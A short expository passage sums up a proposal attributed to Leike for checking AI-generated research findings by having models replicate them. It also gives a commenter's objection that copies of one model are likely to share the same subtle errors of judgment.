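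For work that people struggle to judge by reading, Leike suggests letting models try many things, filtering the findings, and having the models replicate the most interesting results many times. Replication would remove many lucky results. But a commenter on his 2026 essay points out that copies of one model, or closely related models, are likely to make the same subtle errors of judgment. Human research groups, by contrast, can correct one another partly because they make different errors.
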